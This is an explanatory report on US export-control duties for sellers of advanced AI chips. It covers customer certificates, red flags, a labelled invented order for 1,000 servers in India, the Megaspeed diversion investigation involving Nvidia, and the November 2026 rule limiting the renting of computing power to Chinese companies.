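- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale, with a copy of its business licence if it is new to the seller
- whether it will use the items itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power
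- the name and address of the end user, if that is someone else
- the addresses for delivery and installation
- the location of the customer's and the end user's headquarters, or those of their ultimate parents
- a list of the items, with their export classification numbers
- a promise not to export or transfer them for restricted military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction
- from a cloud provider, a statement that it does not give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries access to the chips for training AI models
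- a promise to follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to later buyers
- the signature, job title, phone number and email address of the person signing, with the date

BIS does not intend this list to replace forms that already work for a seller. It advises sellers to read the answers critically, for example by checking whether the phone number belongs to the country where the customer says it is located. A customer's unwillingness to sign part of the certificate may be a red flag.

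The suggested wording about tenants has gaps. A cloud provider could truthfully sign the statement about training while renting chips to a Chinese company that uses them only to run finished models. The broader red flag, about users headquartered in China, would cover that company but not a Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent. A careful seller would ask where every tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, whatever the tenant does with the chips.

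The attestation comes from the data centre, which may be a different company from the one buying the servers. It should confirm that the end user has permission to operate there and that the building can run that type of server. BIS recommends backing it up with a site visit or an independent certified auditor. It also helps to ask for numbers, such as how many megawatts are free and from what date, because "adequate power" is difficult to check.

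The certificate commits the buyer to specific answers that the seller can compare with leases, shipping papers and what its own engineers see on site. The signature alone proves little, because a dishonest buyer will sign whatever the seller sends.

### Which duties are binding

| Step | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Getting a licence when the item, destination, recipient or use calls for one | Binding |
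| Not going ahead while knowing of a past or coming violation | Binding |
| Warning the buyer about restricted data-centre uses, when the shipment itself needs no licence | Binding since 19 November 2026 |
| Collecting the data centre's checks on its own customers | BIS has expected it since 19 November 2026, and a refusal creates a presumption of knowledge |
| Resolving red flags | Guidance, but a seller that ignores one risks having "knowledge" |
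| Certificates, attestations, site visits and the other May 2025 actions | Advice |

The second row is General Prohibition Ten, one of the ten basic bans that BIS lists in the EAR. It also applies after delivery, so if a server maker learns that a customer has moved its machines to China without a licence, it cannot simply keep servicing them.

Neither set of guidance is a regulation. The older set states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* makes the same point about the May 2025 documents, but describes them as setting new standards for what industry should know. A seller that skips a site visit therefore breaks no rule, provided it sells to a lawful buyer.

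Suppose a seller ships chips to a company that could not name an installation address, and the chips turn up in China. The seller's emails show that it noticed the missing address but didn't ask about it. BIS has published guidance that an unknown address is a sign of diversion, so the seller will struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that ignoring a red flag may be evidence of "reason to know". Morrison Foerster adds that BIS could treat poor diligence as an aggravating factor when it decides on a penalty.

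Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, told chip makers to expect BIS to use the guidance as groundwork for enforcement cases based on "high probability". That prediction follows from the definition, because the more precisely BIS describes the signs of diversion, the harder it is for a seller to claim that it did not recognise them.

The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to tell buyers when renting out the chips would need a licence and who would have to get it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers must also tell buyers to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review.

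It is less clear whether sellers must check tenants. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes "robust due diligence" as required, but the note in the rule says only that an exporter "will be expected to" obtain the information. This may matter little in practice, because a seller without the information has trouble showing that it lacked knowledge.

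### An invented order for 1,000 servers

Suppose that in December 2026 Larkfield Compute, an invented Indian company, asks a distributor for 1,000 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It plans to put them in a rented hall near Chennai and rent out the computing power.

The example is set in India because a shipment there, unlike one to Malaysia, doesn't need a licence on account of its destination alone.

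#### The first search

The company register shows that Larkfield dates from 2018. It was the Indian unit of a Chinese games publisher until 2024, when it was sold and took its present name. All its shares now belong to a holding company owned by an Indian businessman who made his money from furniture shops.

The distributor searches the US lists for Larkfield's old and new names, the holding company and the businessman, and finds no matches. It finds no listed shareholder either, so ownership thresholds do not apply. Larkfield also passes the incorporation test because it was incorporated in 2018, before October 2022.

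Larkfield received no advanced chips before October 2022, and its website is a single page. Its owner has no background in computing, and the company has never done anything on this scale. The distributor therefore has to verify some of what Larkfield tells it, although these facts don't make diversion highly probable. A rich outsider may simply want to enter a booming industry.

#### How much power would the servers need?

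BIS's guidance gives no power figure for a server. This estimate assumes 10 kilowatts for each one, plus 30% for cooling and other equipment:

- Servers: 1,000 × 10 kilowatts = 10 megawatts
- Servers and cooling: 10 megawatts × 1.3 = 13 megawatts

The order therefore reaches BIS's 10-megawatt mark on the servers alone. If each server drew only 8 kilowatts, they would need 8 megawatts, or 10.4 with cooling. The guidance doesn't specify whether cooling counts, but a distributor this close to the mark should assume it does.

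BIS considers that ten-megawatt data centres "merit additional scrutiny" because they could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models with military uses, though ten megawatts is not a legal limit. The threshold refers to the size of the data centre, not the order, so an order of 50 servers for a 20-megawatt building would deserve the same attention.

#### The questions

The order comes to $300 million at an assumed $300,000 a server, far more than a chain of furniture shops is likely to earn. The distributor sends Larkfield these questions and asks for documents with each answer.

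| Question | Answer that would help clear the sale | Answer that would stop it, at least without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| What ties does the former Chinese parent still have to Larkfield? | None, as the sale agreement and accounts show | It lent the businessman the purchase price and guarantees Larkfield's debts |
| Who is paying for the servers? | A named bank and named investors | A third party that Larkfield won't identify |
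| Where do the managers of Larkfield and its holding company work? | In India, with contracts and an office to match | Most of them work in Shenzhen |
| Who will install and run the servers? | Engineers whom Larkfield has already hired | Nobody yet, and Larkfield doesn't want the maker to install them |
| Where will the servers go? | A hall with a signed lease and 13 megawatts free | An address to follow after payment |
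| Will Larkfield resell or move any of them? | No, or only to a named buyer that the distributor can check | It wants to keep its options open |
| Who will rent the computing power, and where are their ultimate parents? | Named tenants with no parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country | The names are confidential |

Larkfield may give a truthful answer that still raises a concern. If most of its managers work in Shenzhen, its headquarters may be there too, and the distributor would then need a licence even if every server stays in Chennai.

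#### The replies

Most of Larkfield's answers are good. An Indian bank is lending most of the money and will hold the servers as security. The businessman shows that he bought the company with money from selling his shops, and he has hired an operations director from an Indian telecoms group. The former parent shares no loans, contracts or staff with Larkfield.

The data centre's attestation is less reassuring. The centre has only 6 megawatts free until a second hall opens in June. At 13 kilowatts a server, including cooling, that is enough for about 460 of the 1,000 servers. The other 540 would sit in boxes, where they would be easy to send elsewhere. The distributor can visit the site and ask the power company when the second hall will be connected. If the hall is on schedule, the distributor can ship 460 servers now and the rest in June.

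The tenant list is a bigger problem, because a Singapore company will take 60% of the capacity and Larkfield refuses to identify that company's parent. The tenant's share is 600 servers, or 4,800 chips. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, which gives the tenant about 76 million TPP. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Ninety-five of these servers would exceed that limit.

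The distributor doesn't know that the tenant has a Chinese parent. But under the new rule, if a data centre doesn't provide enough information about its customers, the seller is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves this before shipping. A few months earlier, the same failure would have been a red flag but wouldn't have created that presumption.

#### The decision

The distributor puts the whole order on hold. Shipping the first 460 servers would not avoid the problem, because 60% of them is 276, far more than 95.

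If the tenant proves that it belongs to a Japanese carmaker, that explains the red flag, and the distributor can ship the first batch once it has a signed certificate from Larkfield. If the tenant's parent is in Shanghai, the distributor can apply for a licence, which BIS would consider case by case. If Larkfield still won't answer, the distributor should drop the order or send BIS all the information it has and wait.

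Larkfield might also come back a week later with a different tenant. The distributor should then ask what happened to the first one, since the same customer could be behind the new name. Whatever it decides, it should keep a record of its questions, the answers and its reasons, partly because the November rule imposed its own record-keeping duties.

### Chip maker, server maker and distributor

In this example, Nvidia sold the chips to a server maker, which sold the finished machines to the distributor. Each company is judged on what it knew itself. BIS's guidance does not give each company separate tasks, so in practice the checks each company does depend on what it can see.

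The distributor deals directly with Larkfield. It is the natural company to collect the certificate, the ownership documents and the list of tenants.

A server maker knows how much power and cooling its machines need and often installs them, so it can judge the data centre's attestation better than anyone else in the supply chain. It will also notice if a buyer turns down installation that customers normally want.

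Nvidia is furthest from Larkfield but has the widest view, so it can see whether a company that was unknown a year ago is buying through several distributors at once. Repair and support requests may also show it where chips have ended up. Under BIS's Red Flag 22, a company that receives such a request has to resolve any doubt about whether the item had the licence it needed.

BIS suggested in 2004 that the amount of checking should depend on a company's position. It would have expected more checking from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment in an industry it knew well than from a distributor selling standard equipment off the shelf. That proposal has no legal force, and it would not help Larkfield's distributor much anyway, because an order for 1,000 AI servers is not an off-the-shelf sale and the distributor can ask questions while negotiating it.

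The KYC guidance lets a seller accept its customer's statements and repeat them in its own export documents unless a red flag obliges it to verify them. The server maker can therefore accept the distributor's file on Larkfield, and Nvidia can accept the server maker's account of where the chips are going.

A seller's check must include the end user. Red Flag 21 applies when the ultimate owner or user of an order is uncertain, particularly for goods where the seller would normally know. BIS gives advanced computing items as an example. If the distributor orders 1,000 servers for "a cloud customer in India", the server maker has to ask who that customer is.

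A seller also cannot rely on another company's check once its own information contradicts it. Suppose the distributor has cleared Larkfield, and then a Larkfield engineer asks the server maker for manuals in Chinese and support during Beijing office hours. There may be a good explanation, such as the engineer having stayed on from the old parent. But only the server maker has heard the request, so it has to ask Larkfield about it. It should also tell the distributor, which might otherwise send the next batch based on Larkfield's old answers.

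BIS expects a supplier to data centres abroad to "obtain and be able to provide" information about the data centre's own customer checks. An assurance that someone else has done the checks is no longer enough, so the server maker should get a copy of the distributor's file.

Larkfield has its own duties once it receives the servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new control also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the company holding them had no part in the original sale. If Larkfield signs up a large Chinese tenant next year, it will need a licence from BIS, even if the servers stay in Chennai.

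## What did Megaspeed's suppliers check, and what did they miss?

Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner on 14 November 2023, four days after Swiftdata bought the company and three days before the headquarters test took effect. Megaspeed had almost no revenue that year, but two years later its subsidiaries had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Server makers rather than Nvidia delivered the hardware, so more than one supplier had a chance to check the buyer.

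### How Nvidia vetted its new partner

Nvidia says its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every Cloud Partner before it can receive Nvidia products, even through a server maker. According to *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, a Bloomberg timeline in The Business Times, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the Megaspeed review covered engineering ability, customer commitments, financing, and the land, power and buildings for a data centre. The committed customer was Alibaba.

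These are mainly tests of whether a partner can build a data centre and find customers for it. Alibaba's commitment made Megaspeed more likely to pay its bills, but it also meant a Chinese company would be using the chips. Renting them to Alibaba was lawful at the time.

On ownership, Nvidia decided that Megaspeed was Singaporean, a person close to its compliance division told The New York Times. Nvidia officials said Megaspeed raised no red flags. Four days is a short time to clear a new owner, so Nvidia's staff probably did much of the vetting while Alice Huang's offshore company still owned Megaspeed. They would then have needed to check the ownership again after the sale, but Nvidia has not published its review, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

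### Buying through Inspur's American subsidiary

Megaspeed signed a service agreement with an Alibaba unit in January 2024. Alibaba paid in June, and shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, began that month. The New York Times counted more than 200 of these shipments by June 2025. They were worth nearly $2 billion, about half of it in the first three months. The total was less than 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for the year, so it would hardly have stood out in the worldwide figures, but it made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

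Most of the hardware came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of Inspur. Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because, unlike Inspur, it was not on the Entity List. One record from 27 June 2024 shows Aivres sending $25.4 million worth of servers by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The servers contained H800 chips, a version Nvidia had made for China, so they may have been leftover stock.

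Because the servers left from California, Aivres was probably the exporter. Aivres, which had a blacklisted Chinese parent, would therefore have had to judge whether its customer was Chinese and whether the sale needed a licence. Nvidia was further up the supply chain and had sold its chips to an American company.

The shipping records listed Speedmatrix's address as a storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. When a Times reporter went there in September 2025, the sign advertised a construction company, and employees next door said they rarely saw anyone. The storefront may have been only a registered office, which would be unremarkable, but a seller sending $25 million of servers needs to know where they will be installed.

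### Warnings before May 2025

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a government statement reported by Mint. In September an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed's data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. This worried the agency because some companies show inspectors their hardware and ship it elsewhere afterwards, according to the New York Times. Unopened boxes are also normal in a new data centre that is waiting for power. The officials had no conclusive evidence, but they passed their concerns on to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

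Jensen Huang told senators he learned of the investigation in 2024 but couldn't remember when, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* That December, according to Fortune (2025), The Information reported that Nvidia had asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to verify that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, was not one of the two companies named.

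Megaspeed's purchases then rose in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's limits were due to apply. Any lawful buyer had the same reason to hurry, so the rush is little evidence of wrongdoing by itself. It is more worrying because Megaspeed's first servers were still in boxes in September, yet it was ordering many more in April. A supplier could reasonably have asked whether Megaspeed had anywhere to put them.

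Sometime in May, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 17 May, Jensen Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He reasoned that Nvidia's newest system weighs nearly two tons and nobody could carry it off in a backpack, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. He later testified that by then Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and found no diversion.

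### The "no sell" list

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang testified that visitors got the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look in some of the boxes.

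US agents and Singapore police made their own check on 24 June and interviewed Alice Huang. The check was a post-shipment verification, in which officials go to see whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Megaspeed took part voluntarily. Singapore seized Huang's passport the same day.

BIS's guidance recommends stopping sales after a blocked inspection, but deliveries continued after the block. In November 2025, Speedmatrix imported 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's most advanced, in GB300 systems worth $787 million. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation, puts shipments to Megaspeed at more than $800 million in the eight months after July 2025, so nearly all of it arrived in November.

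Nvidia's description of the list suggests how this could happen. Nvidia refuses to approve a sale if the server maker names a blocked company as the customer for a planned shipment, so the system works only if the server maker gives the name. Teter indicated in his testimony that Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to the companies that assemble its hardware, so they may not have known that the name mattered. The November delivery could have filled an older order, since Megaspeed had taken deposits for Blackwell systems in March, but Nvidia's description covers "any planned shipment", which would include older orders.

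Other suppliers had no way to learn of the decision either. Nvidia kept the list private, and Megaspeed was still an official Cloud Partner in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. A distributor that looked up Megaspeed would have found Nvidia's endorsement and no sign that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

Nvidia has also given two reasons for cutting Megaspeed off. In testimony, it cited the blocked inspection of the boxes. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, four months after the block. Both reasons may have played a part, but the blocked inspection is the only one other suppliers would have needed to know about.

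### The US investigation stalls

In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. BIS had no role. In the following weeks, BIS told its staff to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Teter also emailed the investigators directly, but they declined to meet him.

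The Justice Department had taken over the case by September, and in late 2025 it asked BIS to pause its work. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the order of events does not prove Nvidia's approach caused the transfer. The Justice Department is normally involved when a BIS case turns criminal, and Kessler told his staff to continue according to the rules.

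BIS could have restricted Megaspeed without waiting for criminal charges, but didn't until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's private block. The delay mattered to suppliers because anyone who searched the US lists for Megaspeed during those months would have found nothing. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

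### Nvidia's public assurances

On 7 October 2025, two days before The New York Times revealed the investigation, Nvidia said that in its own inquiry it had "not identified any reason to believe products have been diverted". It added that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed, but did not mention that it had done so on its own. When the Times asked why Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, Nvidia confirmed that there had been none but did not explain why.

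The statement about the government may well have been accurate, but readers would have taken it to mean that Nvidia was still willing to sell. The statement about diversion is harder to defend. Nvidia had no proof of diversion, but its staff had met resistance over some boxes, and that had seemed serious enough to stop sales.

Nvidia gave firmer assurances in November. A spokesperson said on the 15th that visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". On the 20th, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg Television that Nvidia had investigated "every single concern" and found no diversion anywhere.

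### 136,000 chips on paper

Nvidia's staff visited 12 facilities belonging to eight companies in three countries and sent their counts to the US government. Bloomberg compared those counts with customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reported the import totals, and a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC described what the staff saw.

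| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Imports up to November 2025 | About 136,000, worth at least $4.6 billion |
| Blackwell chips among them | More than half, so over 68,000 |
| Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025 | 17,544 |
| Blackwell chips that had arrived earlier | Over 50,000, by subtraction |
| Blackwell chips Nvidia saw in the data centres | A few thousand |
| Gap between Nvidia's count and the customs records | About 50,000 |
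| Chips Nvidia later found in warehouses | Not disclosed |

The gap is about the size of the Blackwell stock that had arrived before November, so Nvidia seems to have seen most of the older chips and very few of the newer ones. Most of the missing hardware was "Bianca boards", circuit boards that carry Blackwell chips. A single board is a small fraction of a rack, so Jensen Huang's argument that Blackwell systems were too heavy to smuggle may not apply to boards shipped separately.

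After Bloomberg asked about the difference, an Nvidia official said staff had gone to separate Megaspeed warehouses and confirmed the boards were there. The official would not say how many boards they had seen, or when and where Megaspeed would use them. It is unclear whether Nvidia knew about the warehouses before Bloomberg asked.

This explanation could be true. Customs records cover only imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, so a chip that moved between the two countries could appear twice. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. But the November shipment works out at about $45,000 a chip, which would make 50,000 chips worth more than $2 billion. A cloud provider earns nothing from hardware in storage, and most of these chips had been there for at least six months. Delays in building data centres are common enough to explain that, but only a full count of the warehouses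 would confirm that the chips are there.

Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The denials may be wrong, since an operator might not know the name of a tenant's customer or might want to avoid a scandal. If they are right, Nvidia's reports to the government were wrong about which operators had the chips as well as how many chips there were.

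### What a site visit can establish

Nvidia's visits are evidence about the chips its staff saw. A careful visit can show that particular machines are in a building on a particular day. Inspectors can match serial numbers with sales records, see whether the machines are running and check that the building has enough power for them.

Nvidia's inspections are evidence only about the chips its staff saw. Inspectors can notice missing chips only if they know how many to expect, and Nvidia may not have known. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia's tabulations undercounted what it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. The Business Times instead describes the shortfall as chips that Nvidia had not seen in the data centres. If Nvidia's sales figures were incomplete, its staff could have found every machine on their list and still missed 50,000 chips.

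A visit also doesn't show what happens to the chips afterward. Tom's Hardware notes cases in which smugglers took chips out of servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits. Surprise and repeat visits make such evasion harder, but inspectors still depend on the customer's permission, as Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes shows.

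Tracing hardware back from where it ends up avoids some of these problems. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a GB300 rack listed in filings about the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. Sending such a rack there legally required a US licence. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan. The reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte would not say who had bought it.

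Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation. Megaspeed also used a picture of the Shanghai project in a 2024 investor presentation, which gave the location of the company's largest data centre only as a "specific area". But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there. The rack's first buyer remains unidentified, though Gigabyte could presumably find the name in its sales records.

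### The checks one by one

The table gives the date of each check and the date when a supplier could have found the answer, because it would be unfair to judge a 2024 sale by 2025 guidance or by facts that reporters uncovered later.

| Check | In force or published | What a supplier could find | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of US lists | Before 2023 | No match for Megaspeed, its owner or its old name | Until 23 November 2026 |
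| Business background | Before 2023 | A former games unit with a new cloud business and a new owner | November 2023 |
| Signs of diversion | Before 2023 | Servers still in boxes | After September 2024 for Nvidia, October 2025 for the public |
| Headquarters | 17 November 2023 | A Singapore company and owner, but directors apparently based in China | 2023 for the register, October 2025 for reports about the directors |
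| Date of incorporation | May 2025 | 2015, which passes | 2015 |
| Advanced chips before October 2022 | May 2025 | Almost certainly none | On request |
| Address | May 2025 | A storefront on the shipping records | June 2024 |
| Data-centre capacity | May 2025 | Hardware in storage, not in use | On request |
| Tenants' headquarters | May 2025 | Alibaba, a Chinese company | 2023 for Nvidia, 2025 for the public |

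Only the first four checks are relevant to the 2024 purchases. A server maker using only public records would have found a clean name and a Singaporean owner. It would also have seen that a company with almost no record in the business was placing a very large order, which is one of the oldest red flags on BIS's list. It should have asked who was paying and where the managers worked. If Megaspeed had named Alibaba as its customer and shown the prepayments, a reasonable supplier might still have gone ahead, because the arrangement was legal.

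The clearest failure that does not depend on hindsight came after US officials told Nvidia about the boxes, which gave it a red flag to resolve. Visiting the sites was a good first step, but by the Times's figures, roughly another billion dollars of hardware reached Megaspeed between the BIS visit and June 2025. Nvidia could have asked its server makers to hold deliveries until Megaspeed had installed the hardware it already had, but nothing public suggests that it did.

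BIS published its AI chip guidance on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline that had prompted Megaspeed's rush. Megaspeed had already made most of its purchases by then. The guidance did apply to the $787 million delivery in November, when the investigation was also already public.

The guidance's test of company age would not have flagged Megaspeed, because its legal entity dates from 2015, even though its name, owner and cloud business date only from 2023.

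The data-centre check would have been the most useful. Megaspeed's largest site had 68.4 megawatts set aside for it. On the assumptions used for the invented order in India, 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and 30% more for cooling, each chip needs about 1.6 kilowatts:

- All imported chips: 136,000 × 1.625 kilowatts = 221 megawatts
- Chips the largest site could run: 68,400 kilowatts ÷ 1.625 = about 42,000

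Blackwell chips use more power than this, so the real shortfall was probably larger. Megaspeed's other sites would have needed more than 150 megawatts combined, and their capacity is not public. A lack of power would support Nvidia's account that the boards were waiting in warehouses. Under the guidance, sellers are also supposed to check for such a lack before they ship.

The tenant check is less conclusive, because having Alibaba as a tenant was a red flag under the guidance but did not make the sale illegal. If Alibaba was using the chips to train AI models, though, Megaspeed could not honestly have signed the certificate that BIS suggests.

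### The landlord and the inventory

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, ran the 68.4-megawatt site. In February 2026 it told its lenders in a letter that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* reported that the letter gave no reason. Bridge was raising billions of dollars at the time, and a tenant under US investigation could have deterred lenders, so the decision doesn't imply that Bridge had found anything wrong.

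The change raises the question of where the servers went. Nvidia had seen a very large number of them there the previous autumn. In December 2025 it had promised more spot checks "in the near future", but it would not say whether it had returned or knew about the change. A supplier that had relied on Nvidia's 2025 inspections would have needed to start its checks again.

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to count all its chips and assess its compliance with US rules. It did not disclose the number or models of chips it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Because Megaspeed is paying for the work, the result will be most convincing if Nvidia and the server makers can compare it with their own sales records. The firm would need to publish serial numbers and locations for that, since a total alone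 would have the same weakness as the 2025 visits.

### The Senate hearing and the independence of the review

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang accepted for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any, but was still investigating.

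In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The EAR's standard is broader, since it also covers awareness of a high probability of diversion.

Senators also asked about his relationship with Alice Huang, which by his account lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. The relationship is relevant here because those dates cover the site visits, the block and the public assurances. US officials separately suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence, an unproven allegation that China denies.

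Some evidence suggests that Nvidia's review was independent. Teter blocked Megaspeed, whose chair, Alice Huang, was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang says he learned of the block only later. Other evidence suggests otherwise. After Singapore detained Alice Huang, she called Jensen Huang, who called Teter to ask what he knew. Teter said he understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to find out what was happening with Megaspeed, and he then contacted the head of BIS. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair at the time. If so, he did not know why it might be a problem for the lawyer responsible for blocking Megaspeed to make inquiries after its chair had sought his chief executive's help.

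An internal Nvidia schedule for July 2025, the month after the block, includes a dinner with Megaspeed in Beijing and an hour with Alice Huang two days later. It is not known whether either meeting took place. Jensen Huang did not tell the board about the relationship, so the directors had no reason to exclude him from decisions about Megaspeed.

Nvidia has since set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on its board and created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence. Compliance staff can now go to the board committee if the chief executive is close to a customer. But they may not have time to look into the customers. The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team.

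Nvidia has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. It runs on the servers, so it can report only on machines that are switched on and would have missed the boards in Megaspeed's warehouses. To track those boards, Nvidia would need its server makers to tell it who was buying, and it would need to tell them which buyers it had blocked.

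## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access add?

Even a full count of Megaspeed's chips would not have shown who was using them. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 addresses the use of chips by placing restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is "interim final", so it already applies, but BIS is collecting comments and may still revise it.

According to National Law Review, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips had three other options: renting them abroad, having them diverted, or designing its own and paying a foreign factory to make them. The rule addresses renting with a new control on data centres, and diversion with a licence requirement for five countries. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled, which matters little to a company that only buys finished hardware. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim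 Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the performance levels that make a chip "advanced" stay the same.

BIS is concerned that Chinese companies could use rented chips for cyber-espionage and disinformation, as well as for the military uses it has cited before. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

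### The data-centre control

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a seller to have a licence to ship advanced computing items if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. "Chinese companies" is shorthand for those that meet the headquarters test, including those with an ultimate parent in Macau or another D:5 country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

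The control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia under this rule because, as National Law Review points out, the chips have not been exported.

As worded, the rule bases the licence requirement on the data centre, not on how a particular chip will be used. If a data centre already rents more than the limit to Chinese tenants, a seller needs a licence to send it any advanced chip, even one meant for a Japanese bank. This may be why Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

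The control continues after delivery, because BIS treats a later change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. It also applies to chips built into a foreign server, because a company that knows of the restricted use can't rely on the EAR's usual exemption for foreign goods with little US content, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

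BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions unless it announces one. It can also tell a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, which removes any argument about what the company knew.

### How many chips reach the limit?

The EAR calculate a chip's TPP from its peak speed:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers

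A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of them a second on 8-bit numbers:

- One H100: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- H100s in the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So the limit falls between 757 H100s, which come to 11,984,824 TPP, and 758, which come to 12,000,656. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for data in which many values are zero, but the EAR use the ordinary speed.

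BIS has not translated the limit into hardware. These are National Law Review's estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |
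| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |

Three GB300 racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, so if the chips were just 3% faster than estimated, it would take three racks rather than four to exceed the limit. A seller near the limit should use the manufacturer's figures for the exact model.

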